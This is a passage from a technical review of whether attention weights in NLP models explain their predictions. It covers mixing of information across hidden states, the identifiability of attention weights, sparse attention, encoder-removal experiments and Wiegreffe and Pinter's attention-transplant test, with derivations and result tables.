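The same example shows why being able to recover a token from a hidden state is not evidence that an attention layer uses it. If the layer scores this hidden state by its second number alone, the weight on the position depends entirely on the neighbour.

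A hidden state can also reveal tokens at other positions. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in GPT-style models, the hidden state at the last token almost always determines the entire prompt. For any two different prompts, the distance between their last hidden states depends so smoothly on the model's parameters that it is either zero for all parameter settings or zero only for a vanishingly small set of them. The proof rules out the first case by constructing a setting in which the two states differ, and then shows that ordinary training does not lead into the vanishingly small set. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no pair with the same last hidden state.

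If recoverability in principle were enough to justify the token reading, a weight on the last position would be a weight on every word in the prompt. The theorem does not cover BERT, and it does not show how easily the words can be read from the vector. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of last states was only 0.001 apart. The algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues used to reconstruct prompts exactly needs the hidden states at all positions, and they left efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computation, since each set of hidden states has only one correct input text. *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* (2024) used a less powerful method, gradient descent, and recovered little of the input from the last layer of small trained transformers.

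Brunner and colleagues' test is therefore more informative than the theorem, because a linear map is a simple operation that an attention layer could also perform. But the test does not show that any attention layer does so. According to *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), it remains an open question how the recoverable information relates to the directions a model uses for prediction.

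### What a gradient norm can measure

The contribution figures need to be interpreted as carefully as the recovery rates. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) describes a gradient as measuring sensitivity to small changes, but replacing one word with another is a large change. Suppose a hidden state is a single number, $h = \tanh(5a)$, and the token's value is $a = 1$. Then $h$ is 0.9999 and its derivative is only about 0.0009, so the token appears to contribute almost nothing. Yet replacing it with a token whose value is $a = -1$ would change $h$ to −0.9999.

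The norm also discards the direction of the response, so a response in dimensions that later layers ignore counts as much as an equally large one in dimensions they use. Brunner and colleagues chose the norm because they wanted to measure the size of each contribution, not whether it counted for or against some decision. The contributions are also relative, so they depend on the length of the text. In a second dataset, where sentences averaged 11 tokens, tokens contributed somewhat more to their own vectors, which Brunner and colleagues attribute to sentence length.

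The 10.7% figure is therefore a relative sensitivity, not the fraction of the token's information that survives or the fraction of the vector that represents the token. It is better for comparing layers, or tokens in one text, than for making absolute claims. *DePass* (2025) instead splits each hidden state into one part per input token, and the parts add up to the hidden state. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) applies Hidden Token Attribution to individual attention heads to correct for mixing.

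### Tests on newer models

BERT's training includes filling in missing tokens at their own positions. Most newer language models instead predict the next token from those to its left, so their training does less to encourage keeping the current token at its position. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on hidden states from Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, each to predict either the token at the same position or one nearby. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell gradually with depth, while accuracy for the next token rose.

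The fall was much sharper at the last token of a word or name that spans several tokens. Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". At the last token of such words, information about both the current and the preceding pieces faded within the early layers. Feucht and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word. If they are right, a weight on the position of "astern" in a later layer is closer to a weight on "northeastern" than to a weight on "astern" itself. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) tested for a similar process in text split into single characters by searching the hidden states at the characters' positions for whole words.

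The Llama classifiers had to choose from vocabularies of 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, while the BERT classifier chose from the few dozen in one text, so the lower Llama accuracy does not prove that the newer models retain less. However, separate evidence suggests that some models actively remove the current token. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined neurons that respond to particular tokens and found that over 80% of them push the hidden state away from the token that triggers them.

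Other experiments changed the information at earlier positions to test whether models use it. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) replaced the hidden states of earlier tokens, in one version with random vectors, and found that those states mattered less in the upper layers. In *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), changing an input token's representation mainly had an effect in roughly the first two-thirds of layers. A large attention weight in an upper layer may therefore matter little, whatever the attended position represents.

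### Weights that the output does not determine

Brunner and colleagues call a head's attention weights *identifiable* if the head's output determines them uniquely. They prove that the weights are not identifiable in long texts by comparing the number of weights with the size of the vectors they multiply. The proof would therefore hold even if every hidden state contained only its own token.

Let $a$ be the row of $n$ weights that a head uses at one position, and let $T$ be a matrix with one row for each of the $n$ positions, containing the vector that the position would add to the output if its weight were 1. The output is then $aT$. In the smaller BERT, each value vector has 64 numbers, so at most 64 rows of $T$ can be linearly independent. If $n$ is larger than 64, there are nonzero rows $\tilde{a}$ for which $\tilde{a}T = 0$, and adding one of them leaves the output unchanged:

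$$(a + \tilde{a})T = aT$$

These rows form a space of at least $n - 64$ dimensions. The new weights must still add up to 1, so the entries of $\tilde{a}$ must add up to 0, which removes at most one dimension. Softmax makes every original weight greater than zero, so adding a small enough multiple of $\tilde{a}$ keeps the new weights from being negative. Texts of more than 65 tokens therefore have infinitely many alternative sets of weights.

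With one number per value vector instead of 64, three tokens are enough to show that different attention weights can give the same output. If the tokens' values are 1, 2 and 3 and their weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2. The output is also 2 if the middle token has none of the weight (0.5, 0 and 0.5) or all of it (0, 1 and 0).

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) found a gap in this argument in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. The head must also be able to produce the alternative weights from its queries and keys, whose limited size restricts the possible patterns of scores across a text. They used Brunner and colleagues' method to construct 1,000 alternatives for each film review of 66 to 128 tokens, and the head could not have produced any of them. They conclude that attention weights are more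 identifiable than the original proof implies, though still not always unique. The correction matters for working out which other weights the head might have computed, but it matters less for reading heat maps, because the alternative weights would give the same output whether or not the head's queries and keys could produce them.

The proof is less relevant to attention pooling, which averages whole hidden states. There it applies only when a text has more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions, and most of the utterances with "some" had 30 tokens or fewer. Static embeddings would not remove the problem in either case, since it depends on the number and size of the vectors, not on whether they contain context.

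As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues proposed *effective attention*, which subtracts the part of the weights that cannot affect the head's output:

$$a^{\perp} = a - \mathrm{proj}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}(a)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}(T)$ is the set of all rows that $T$ turns into zero, and the projection is the part of $a$ that lies in that set. In the example with three tokens, all three sets of weights have the same effective attention, about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These numbers are proportional to the values 1, 2 and 3, and they do not add up to 1. The third token has the largest effective weight, although its original weight was 0.2. If its value had been −3, its effective weight would have been negative. Effective attention is therefore unique, but hard to interpret as a division of attention among tokens.

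Effective attention has been more useful for explaining the large weights on BERT's separator token. When Brunner and colleagues switched to it, the peak on this token in the middle layers disappeared, which fits Clark and colleagues' finding that those weights barely affect predictions. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) repeated the comparison on five language tasks. On a question-answering task, the share of attention patterns dominated by vertical stripes, which mostly reflect weight on marker tokens, fell from 27.9% to 5.1%. The weight on the marker at the start of the text did not fall, contrary to what Brunner and colleagues had suggested from a single example.

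Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, proposed a version of attention called *efficient attention*, whose weights add up to 1. These weights can be negative, although the paper states that they cannot. For example, if the values are 1, 2 and 3 and the original weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the efficient weights are about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. Neither the original weights nor the efficient ones account for the mixing of information between tokens.

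### Sparse attention in text classifiers

The GloVe rerun removed BERT but kept a BiLSTM, so BERT's figures alone cannot show how much mixing was left. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) studied classifiers closer to that rerun. In these, either a BiLSTM or a small transformer with two layers of one head each turned word embeddings into hidden states, and a single attention layer then averaged them. The models classified film reviews from IMDb and SST as positive or negative, and newsgroup posts by topic.

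Meister and colleagues used gradient norms, much like Hidden Token Attribution, to calculate the share $p_i$ of each input token's influence on a hidden state. They then summarised how widely the influence was spread with a normalised entropy:

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

This measure is 0 if one token has all the influence and 1 if all $n$ tokens have the same influence. It does not depend on which token matters most, so it would also detect a hidden state that represented a single word from elsewhere in the text. For the BiLSTM with ordinary softmax attention, the averages were 0.71 on IMDb, 0.75 on the newsgroup posts and 0.93 on SST. In a text of 100 tokens, the value would be 0.71 if 26 tokens shared all the influence equally.

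The researchers conclude that the relationship between hidden states and tokens is "far from one-to-one". That is fair, but a high entropy does not mean that the co-indexed token is unimportant. If that token had a quarter of the influence in a 20-token sentence and the other tokens shared the rest equally, the entropy would be 0.92, almost as high as the SST average, but the co-indexed token would still have more than six times the influence of any other.

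Meister and colleagues also tested whether *sparse attention* would help. It replaces softmax with a function such as *sparsemax*, which can set many weights to exactly zero. Some researchers had argued that this makes models easier to interpret, because only a few positions keep a nonzero weight. Meister and colleagues compared the attention weights with the gradient-based influence of the input tokens on the prediction, and also with that of the hidden states. The table gives the average Kendall's $\tau$ for IMDb, the newsgroup posts and SST, in that order.

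| Encoder | Attention function | Agreement with influence of tokens | Agreement with influence of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Softmax | 0.36, 0.24, 0.25 | 0.77, 0.78, 0.80 |
| BiLSTM | Sparsemax | 0.31, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 |
| Transformer | Softmax | 0.67, 0.54, 0.72 | 0.76, 0.62, 0.89 |
| Transformer | Sparsemax | 0.44, 0.47, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.76, 0.88 |

With a BiLSTM, sparse weights are an almost perfect guide to which hidden states influence the prediction, but a poor guide to which words do. Mixing would produce this gap between the two columns. For the transformer, agreement with the tokens is better under softmax and falls on all three datasets under sparsemax. However, the result depends partly on how influence is measured. When the researchers removed hidden states instead of computing gradients, the transformer's agreement with the hidden states was low,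 between 0.05 and 0.25, and no better overall than its agreement with the tokens.

Meister and colleagues also suggest that sparse attention may increase mixing, but their evidence for this is weaker. The entropy of the hidden states was slightly lower with sparsemax than with softmax in five of six comparisons, which suggests less mixing. They also report that influence on the prediction spreads over more tokens as attention becomes sparser, but the correlations they give between sparsity and entropy are negative, which would mean that influence becomes more concentrated. It is safer to conclude only that sparse attention fails to restore the link between weights and words.

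In a further experiment, the researchers forced the attention weights of a BiLSTM far from their original values while keeping its other parameters fixed, and accuracy on IMDb fell from 0.90 to 0.76. When they instead trained a new model from scratch to have equally different attention weights, accuracy was 0.90. They infer that the new encoder had moved the information to the positions that now received weight. The retrained BiLSTM in the GloVe rerun could also have moved information between positions.

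## Removing the encoder in text classifiers

The GloVe rerun left a BiLSTM between the static vectors and the attention weights. Two experiments from 2019 had already included models without one, in which attention pools vectors that depend only on the word at each position. Comparing these models with recurrent ones trained on the same data gives some idea of how much mixing between positions contributes to the poor fit between attention weights and word importance.

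Researchers still use the recurrent design that these experiments put in doubt. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) pools the hidden states of a BiLSTM into a vector that it claims "emphasizes the most informative tokens in the review". *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) uses the same architecture because it is among the most studied and is the most controversial in the debate over explanation.

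### An encoder that reads each word alone

Jain and Wallace trained models on twelve datasets for text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Most of their results concern a BiLSTM, but for contrast they also trained versions with what they call an "average" encoder. It multiplies each word's embedding $e_t$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector and sets any negative numbers to zero:

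$$h_t = \max(0,\; W e_t + b)$$

$W$ and $b$ are the same at every position, so a word has the same $h_t$ wherever it occurs. The embeddings started as pretrained static vectors, from GloVe for two of the datasets and from similar methods for most of the others. The averaging in the encoder's name happens in the attention pooling above it, not in the encoder itself.

For each test text, Jain and Wallace ranked the tokens by attention weight and by a gradient measure of their importance to the prediction, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on the order of 70% of token pairs. The table gives the average $\tau$ for six of the datasets.

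| Dataset | Task | BiLSTM | Average encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of sentences from film reviews | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| ADR Tweets | Whether a tweet reports a drug's side effect | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| CNN | Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI 2 | Questions that require two facts from a story | 0.17 | 0.84 |

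On 20 Newsgroups, attention and gradients ranked about 55% of token pairs in the same order with the BiLSTM, little better than chance, and about 83% with the average encoder. Agreement was higher with the average encoder on all twelve datasets, by a mean of about 0.37.

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the comparison on hospital records averaging more than 2,500 tokens. The tasks were to predict outcomes such as death within a year or complications after surgery. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 with a BiLSTM and from 0.55 to 0.89 with an encoder that transforms each word alone. A logistic regression on word counts did about as well on these tasks as the BiLSTM with attention. So the BiLSTM's attention weights reflected the words poorly even where the model gained little or nothing from context.

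### Why part of the gradient result follows from the design

The higher agreement is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the output layer and $\sigma$ the function that turns a score into a probability. The prediction is then

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(z), \qquad z = \sum_t \alpha_t\, \theta^\top h_t$$

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. They wanted to know how much the output changes when a word's vector changes slightly and the heat map stays as it is. With the average encoder, $h_t$ depends only on $e_t$, so changing $e_t$ affects just one term of the sum:

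$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial e_t} = \sigma'(z)\; \alpha_t\; J_t^\top \theta$$

Here $J_t$ contains the derivatives of $h_t$ with respect to $e_t$. To get one number per token, Jain and Wallace in effect multiplied this gradient by the word's own vector and took the absolute value:

$$g_t = \sigma'(z)\; \alpha_t\; c_t, \qquad c_t = \left|\theta^\top J_t\, e_t\right|$$

The first factor is the same for every token in a text, so it does not affect the ranking. The last factor, $c_t$, depends only on the word and measures how strongly that word pushes the prediction per unit of attention. The comparison is therefore between $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_t c_t$, which share the factor $\alpha_t$.

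The quantities $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_t c_t$ tend to agree even when $\alpha_t$ and $c_t$ are unrelated. If $\log \alpha_t$ and $\log c_t$ are independent and normally distributed, the expected $\tau$ between $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_t c_t$ is $(2/\pi)\arcsin\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $\log \alpha_t$ and $\log(\alpha_t c_t)$. This gives 0.5 if $\log \alpha_t$ and $\log c_t$ have the same standard deviation, and 0.70 if the standard deviation of $\log \alpha_t$ is twice as large. Jain and Wallace found a similar value, 0.69, on SST. A correlation of that size is therefore no evidence that the model had learned to give influential words larger attention weights.

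This does not make the comparison worthless. In a model without mixing, a token can affect the pooled vector only through its own position, and that is the condition the token reading needs. The high figures for the average encoder show what agreement looks like when the condition holds. The low figures for the BiLSTM are the real finding, because nothing in the design requires them. With attention still fixed, the BiLSTM's gradient is

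$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial e_t} = \sigma'(z) \sum_i \alpha_i \left(\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial e_t}\right)^{\!\top} \theta$$

If training had made each hidden state depend almost entirely on its own token, the terms with $i \neq t$ would be close to zero and the expression would reduce to the earlier one. A low $\tau$ suggests that these terms are not close to zero.

However, a low $\tau$ can exaggerate the mixing, because Kendall's $\tau$ counts a pair of tokens with tiny attention weights as much as a pair at the top. For example, a token with a weight of 0.001 might sit next to a word with a weight of 0.3. If the neighbour's hidden state is only 1% as sensitive to the token as the token's own hidden state is, the route through the neighbour contributes 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, three times as much as the direct route. A little mixing can therefore scramble the order of the many tokens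 with tiny weights and leave the top of the heat map almost intact.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, rejected Kendall's $\tau$ for a similar reason, arguing that the order of the lowest-ranked tokens is largely noise. They used Pearson's correlation, which depends more on the large values. On the IMDB film reviews, the correlation between an LSTM's attention weights and the gradients was 0.80, while Jain and Wallace's $\tau$ for their BiLSTM was 0.37. The two figures are not directly comparable because both the models and the measures differ, but a $\tau$ of 0.37 is compatible with good agreement on the words with the largest weights. On bAbI 2, Pearson's correlation was only 0.16.

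Jain and Wallace had anticipated the complaint about noise, and argued that noise should have lowered the average encoder's correlations too. The derivation weakens that argument, because the shared factor $\alpha_t$ keeps even the lowest-ranked tokens roughly in order in the average encoder.

Jain and Wallace held attention fixed, but the shared factor also appears without that restriction. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) proved this in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* for a classifier with one attention layer directly above its word and position vectors. They let the attention weights respond to the change in the word, which adds a second term to the gradient, and for each head $\alpha_t$ multiplies that term too. They note that the result may not hold for deeper models, where the vectors under the attention layer already contain context.

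### Leaving words out

Jain and Wallace's other measure of importance was leave-one-out. With the BiLSTM, attention correlated with this measure about as weakly as with gradients, with $\tau$ at about 0.34 on SST, 0.10 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.11 on bAbI 2. With the average encoder, the correlations were about 0.375 higher on average, almost the same gap as for gradients.

This result is less exposed to the problem of the shared factor, although not free of it. Let $s_t = \theta^\top h_t$ be the score of word $t$, and let $r_t$ be the score of the text without that word. In the average encoder, deleting a word leaves the other hidden states as they were, and their attention weights grow in proportion so that they still add up to 1. The full score is therefore $z = \alpha_t s_t + (1 - \alpha_t) r_t$, and deleting the word changes it by

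$$r_t - z = \alpha_t\,(r_t - s_t)$$

The attention weight is again one factor, and the other is now the difference between the word and the rest of the text. A heavily weighted word has little effect if the remaining words support the same prediction just as strongly. The table shows this calculation for an invented three-word review, with $b$ set to zero so that $c_t$ is the size of the word's score.

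| Word | Attention weight | Score of the word | Gradient measure, $\alpha_t c_t$ | Change in the score when deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | −0.45 |
| moving | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.13 |
| slow | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | +0.30 |

The gradient measure ranks the words in the same order as attention, so $\tau$ is 1. Leave-one-out ranks "slow" ahead of "moving" because "slow" is the only word that pushes the prediction the other way, and $\tau$ falls to 1/3. A high correlation with leave-one-out therefore depends more on where the model puts its attention, and does not require assuming that attention stays fixed.

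Lopardo and colleagues' second theorem gives a similar result for LIME, a method that deletes many random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For long texts, a word's LIME score is approximately proportional to its attention weight times its contribution, minus the same product for the blank token that replaces it. Perturbing the input is therefore not a wholly independent check on attention in a model without mixing. However, LIME also reflects the effect of the output layer, so a word with a large attention weight can get a LIME score near zero if that layer cancels its contribution.

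### Erasing hidden states until the decision changes

While Jain and Wallace compared rankings of words, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked whether attention could even rank the vectors it applies to by importance. They set the attention weights on some hidden states to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran only the output layer, leaving the encoder's computation unchanged.

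The models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some had a single attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with one layer that pooled the words of each sentence and a second that pooled the sentences. Serrano and Smith gave each design three kinds of encoder with different reach:

- a recurrent encoder, in which each hidden state can depend on the whole sequence;
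- a convolutional encoder, in which it depends on the word and at most two neighbours on either side;
- no encoder at all, so that attention applies directly to the word embeddings.

For each text, the experiment erased hidden states in descending order of attention weight until the predicted class changed, then repeated this with three other orders: random, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and by the product of that gradient and the weight. If attention ranks importance well, erasing the few states with the largest weights should change the class, and no other order should need far fewer erasures.

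In the recurrent models with a single attention layer, removing hidden states in order of attention weight usually changed the decision only after a very large fraction had been removed, although most of the weights in texts of this length are tiny. Removing them in gradient order often changed the decision after far fewer removals. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse.

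The fraction of words needed fell sharply with the convolutional encoder and again with no encoder. On Amazon, the model without an encoder still had a long tail of texts that needed a large fraction, but at most 12.4% of texts needed more than half their words, whichever order was used. Attention also improved relative to the other ways of ordering words. Without an encoder, it was generally as good as gradients or better, although the product of the two was often better still.

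Serrano and Smith conclude that the recurrent encoder spreads the signal from a few informative words over many hidden states. Suppose that "terrible" determines how a review is classified, and that 50 hidden states each contain enough of its meaning to produce that classification. Erasing the state at "terrible" leaves 49 others, so the classification probably won't change. In the single-layer model without an encoder, erasing a position is the same as deleting the word, because no other vector contains information about it.

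The hierarchical models showed the same trend more weakly. They are a less suitable test because the final attention layer pools only a handful of sentences, and a convolution over neighbouring sentences already covers much of the text. Removing the encoder also leaves some mixing in these models, since each sentence vector still combines the words in the sentence.

### Are simpler models just easier to upset?

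The fraction may also have fallen because decisions are easier to change in the models without an encoder. Even erasing in a random order usually changed these models' decisions sooner than it did with an encoder. Serrano and Smith took this as a sign that the decisions are more brittle, especially on Amazon. Without an encoder, each word embedding has to encode evidence for a rating on its own, and words such as "like" and "love" hardly distinguish an 8 from a 9. If a decision is close to the boundary, erasing almost anything will change it, whether or not attention identifies the important words.

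Brittleness cannot explain all of their results. It should help all the orders, yet the attention order also caught up with the gradient order when the encoder was removed. It is also hard to see how brittleness would raise the rank correlations that Jain and Wallace found, since these depend on the order of the effects, not their size.

The results in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) help separate the two explanations. Chrysostomou and Aletras compared five encoders on five datasets, with two ways of scoring attention. They deleted words from the input instead of erasing hidden states, so the operation is the same for every encoder. The average fraction of words they had to delete, in order of attention weight, was 0.41 for an encoder that processes each word alone, 0.45 for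 a convolutional encoder, 0.56 for a BiLSTM and 0.59 for BERT with a pooling layer on top.

They also ranked the words by methods that ignore attention. *Word omission* leaves out one word at a time and measures the change in the predicted class's probability. *Integrated gradients* adds up the gradients along a path from a zero vector to the word's vector. The table shows their results averaged over the datasets and scoring functions.

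| Order of deletion | Each word alone | BiLSTM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Word omission | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The BiLSTM withstands more deletions whatever the order, so the other encoder's decisions are probably more brittle. The difference is largest when the ranking comes from attention, which suggests that attention has a further problem in the BiLSTM. However, roughly 40% to 70% of that gap also appears with rankings that don't use attention. This division is rough because word omission and integrated gradients may work less well on a BiLSTM.

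Comparing tokens with hidden states within one trained network avoids the problem, because the network is equally brittle in both cases. Meister and colleagues repeated their comparison of the two by removing them one at a time instead of computing gradients. In the BiLSTM with softmax attention, the correlation between attention weight and the effect of removal was 0.31 for tokens and 0.79 for hidden states on IMDB, 0.17 and 0.70 on 20 Newsgroups, and 0.35 and 0.49 on SST. The attention weight is a factor in the leave-one-out formula for the effect of removing a hidden state, so good agreement is expected for the hidden states of any pooling model. The link weakens between the hidden states and the tokens, where the encoder mixes information from different tokens.

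High agreement for single hidden states is compatible with Serrano and Smith's finding that decisions change slowly as vectors are erased. The hidden state with the largest attention weight may affect the decision more than any other hidden state does, yet still have little effect. In their hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, erasing the sentence vector with the largest weight changed the decision in only 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset.

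These results support the view that mixing is one reason attention weights match the importance of words poorly, but they don't show that it is the only reason. Jain and Wallace's rank correlations and Meister and colleagues' comparison are better evidence of mixing's effect than the number of erasures, which brittleness also affects.

### Two other explanations

As an alternative, *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* argues that when a model reads a single text, with no question or second text to compare, attention pooling acts as a gate that lets more or less of each hidden state through. On this view, the weights do not reflect the reasons for the prediction. As evidence, the paper reports that training and testing with uniform weights lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point on four single-text datasets, but by more than 40 points on the bAbI questions.

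This may explain why shuffling the weights often has little effect. Jain and colleagues found that, with all three of their encoders, including the one that transforms each word alone, very different weights left most predictions on clinical notes unchanged. Removing the mixing between words therefore guarantees that a weight falls on a single word, but not that the prediction depends on how the model distributes its weights.

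The gate account fits the rank correlations less well. It predicts low correlations on single texts whatever the encoder, but the average encoder's ranged from about 0.65 to 0.81. It also predicts higher correlations when there is a question, but the BiLSTM's were between 0.17 and 0.30 on the four question-answering datasets, lower than on every single-text dataset except 20 Newsgroups. The paper does find that attention matches importance better on paired texts, but it measures importance by removing what the attention weights apply to, which in a BiLSTM are hidden states, not words.

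Mohankumar and colleagues blame the similarity of the hidden states, which makes the choice of weights matter little. They measured this similarity with *conicity*, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean hidden state:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(h_i, \bar{h})$$

"Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models" measures conicity, the average cosine similarity between an LSTM's hidden states and their mean. Conicity in its standard LSTMs was between 0.43 and 0.77, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. On 20 Newsgroups, training with a penalty on conicity reduced it from 0.77 to 0.15 and lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. With the penalty, erasing hidden states in order of attention weight changed decisions after far fewer erasures on several datasets.

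These models still read the whole text, so a recurrent encoder does not have to make decisions so resistant to erasure. But conicity measures how similar the hidden states are, not how much the encoder mixes information between positions. Adding the same large vector to every hidden state would make them all alike without moving information between positions. An encoder could also swap the contents of two positions, which would leave the conicity unchanged but make a heat map highlight the wrong words. So although low conicity makes the attention weights affect the decision more, it does not establish that position $i$ represents token $i$.

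### The cost in accuracy

Removing context makes a model easier to interpret, but the result is a different and usually worse model. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Serrano and Smith's models with a single attention layer.

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder | Convolutional encoder | No encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 75.5 | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| IMDB | 49.1 | 48.2 | 45.4 |
| Amazon | 56.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
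| Yelp | 62.3 | 60.7 | 58.2 |

The loss is smallest on Yahoo Answers (3.2 points), where single words such as "basketball" often indicate the topic, and largest on Amazon (6.4 points). A model that pools word embeddings without an encoder or position vectors ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "not good, just cheap" from "good, not just cheap". The two Amazon models must disagree on at least 6.4% of the test reviews, and probably disagree on many more, since each may get some right that the other gets wrong. On those reviews, a heat map from the simpler model explains a decision that the recurrent model did not make.

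Removing the encoder lowers accuracy most on question answering. Jain and Wallace report that their models without a recurrent encoder did about as well as the BiLSTM on classification but much worse on question answering. In Mohankumar and colleagues' experiments, replacing the LSTM with a network that processes each word alone lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 42.0% on bAbI 1, whose questions each require one fact from a story, and from 63.1% to 37.4% on questions about CNN news articles.

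## Moving trained attention weights onto a model without context

A classifier retrained without an encoder learns its own attention weights, so its heat maps give little information about the original model's weights. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested the original weights instead. They trained a BiLSTM with attention pooling, recorded the weight it gave to every position in every text, and imposed those weights on a second model that processes each word alone.

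### Four sources of weights

The second model turns each word embedding $e_t$ into a hidden state without looking at the other words, then pools the hidden states using weights $\alpha_t$ that it did not choose:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta^\top \sum_t \alpha_t \tanh(W e_t + b)\Big)$$

The weights stay fixed in both training and testing, while the model learns $W$, $b$ and $\theta$. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared four kinds:

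- uniform weights, which treat all words alike;
- weights that the word-by-word model learns for itself, much like the "average" models of Jain and Wallace, whose claim that attention is not explanation the study was answering;
- weights from the trained BiLSTM;
- adversarial weights, from another BiLSTM trained to make the same predictions with very different attention.

The table gives their F1 scores, with the BiLSTM's own scores for comparison. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. The last row, calculated from the class sizes, gives the F1 score of a model that labels every test case positive.

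| Model | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word | Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word | Learned by this model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word | From the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word | Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| BiLSTM | Uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
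| BiLSTM | Learned by this model | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Always positive | None | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On all four datasets, the word-by-word model performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, which in turn worked better than uniform weights. On Diabetes, where the discharge summaries average 1,858 tokens, uniform weights did little better than labeling every patient diabetic, but the BiLSTM's weights brought the word-by-word model's performance close to the BiLSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights encode "some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent".

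The BiLSTM's weights beat the learned ones by 0.054 on Diabetes, 0.017 on IMDb and 0.007 on SST. The SST difference amounts to roughly a dozen of the 1,725 test sentences and could easily be chance, since the study gives only one score per condition, with no spread over training runs. The gains on Diabetes and IMDb are better evidence.

### What the transplant tests

The transplant uses the BiLSTM's own weights, whereas the GloVe rerun uses one model's weights as evidence about another's. In the word-by-word model, a heavy weight on a position can only increase the contribution of the word at that position. If the BiLSTM had stored the meaning of "terrible" at the next full stop and put its weight there, the word-by-word model would receive mostly the vector for a full stop and would probably do badly.

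However, the transplant discards the hidden states that the weights originally multiplied. A high score shows that heavy weights tend to fall on words that are informative about the label. This would happen if the weights reflected the input tokens, but it would also happen if the encoder mixed a good deal of information across positions while keeping the most informative hidden states near the informative words. The score is also an average over a test set, so it cannot show whether the heat map of any one text is accurate.

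Wiegreffe and Pinter did not claim otherwise, and in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) they warned a general audience about mixing. Both sides of the dispute later repeated the warning in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020).

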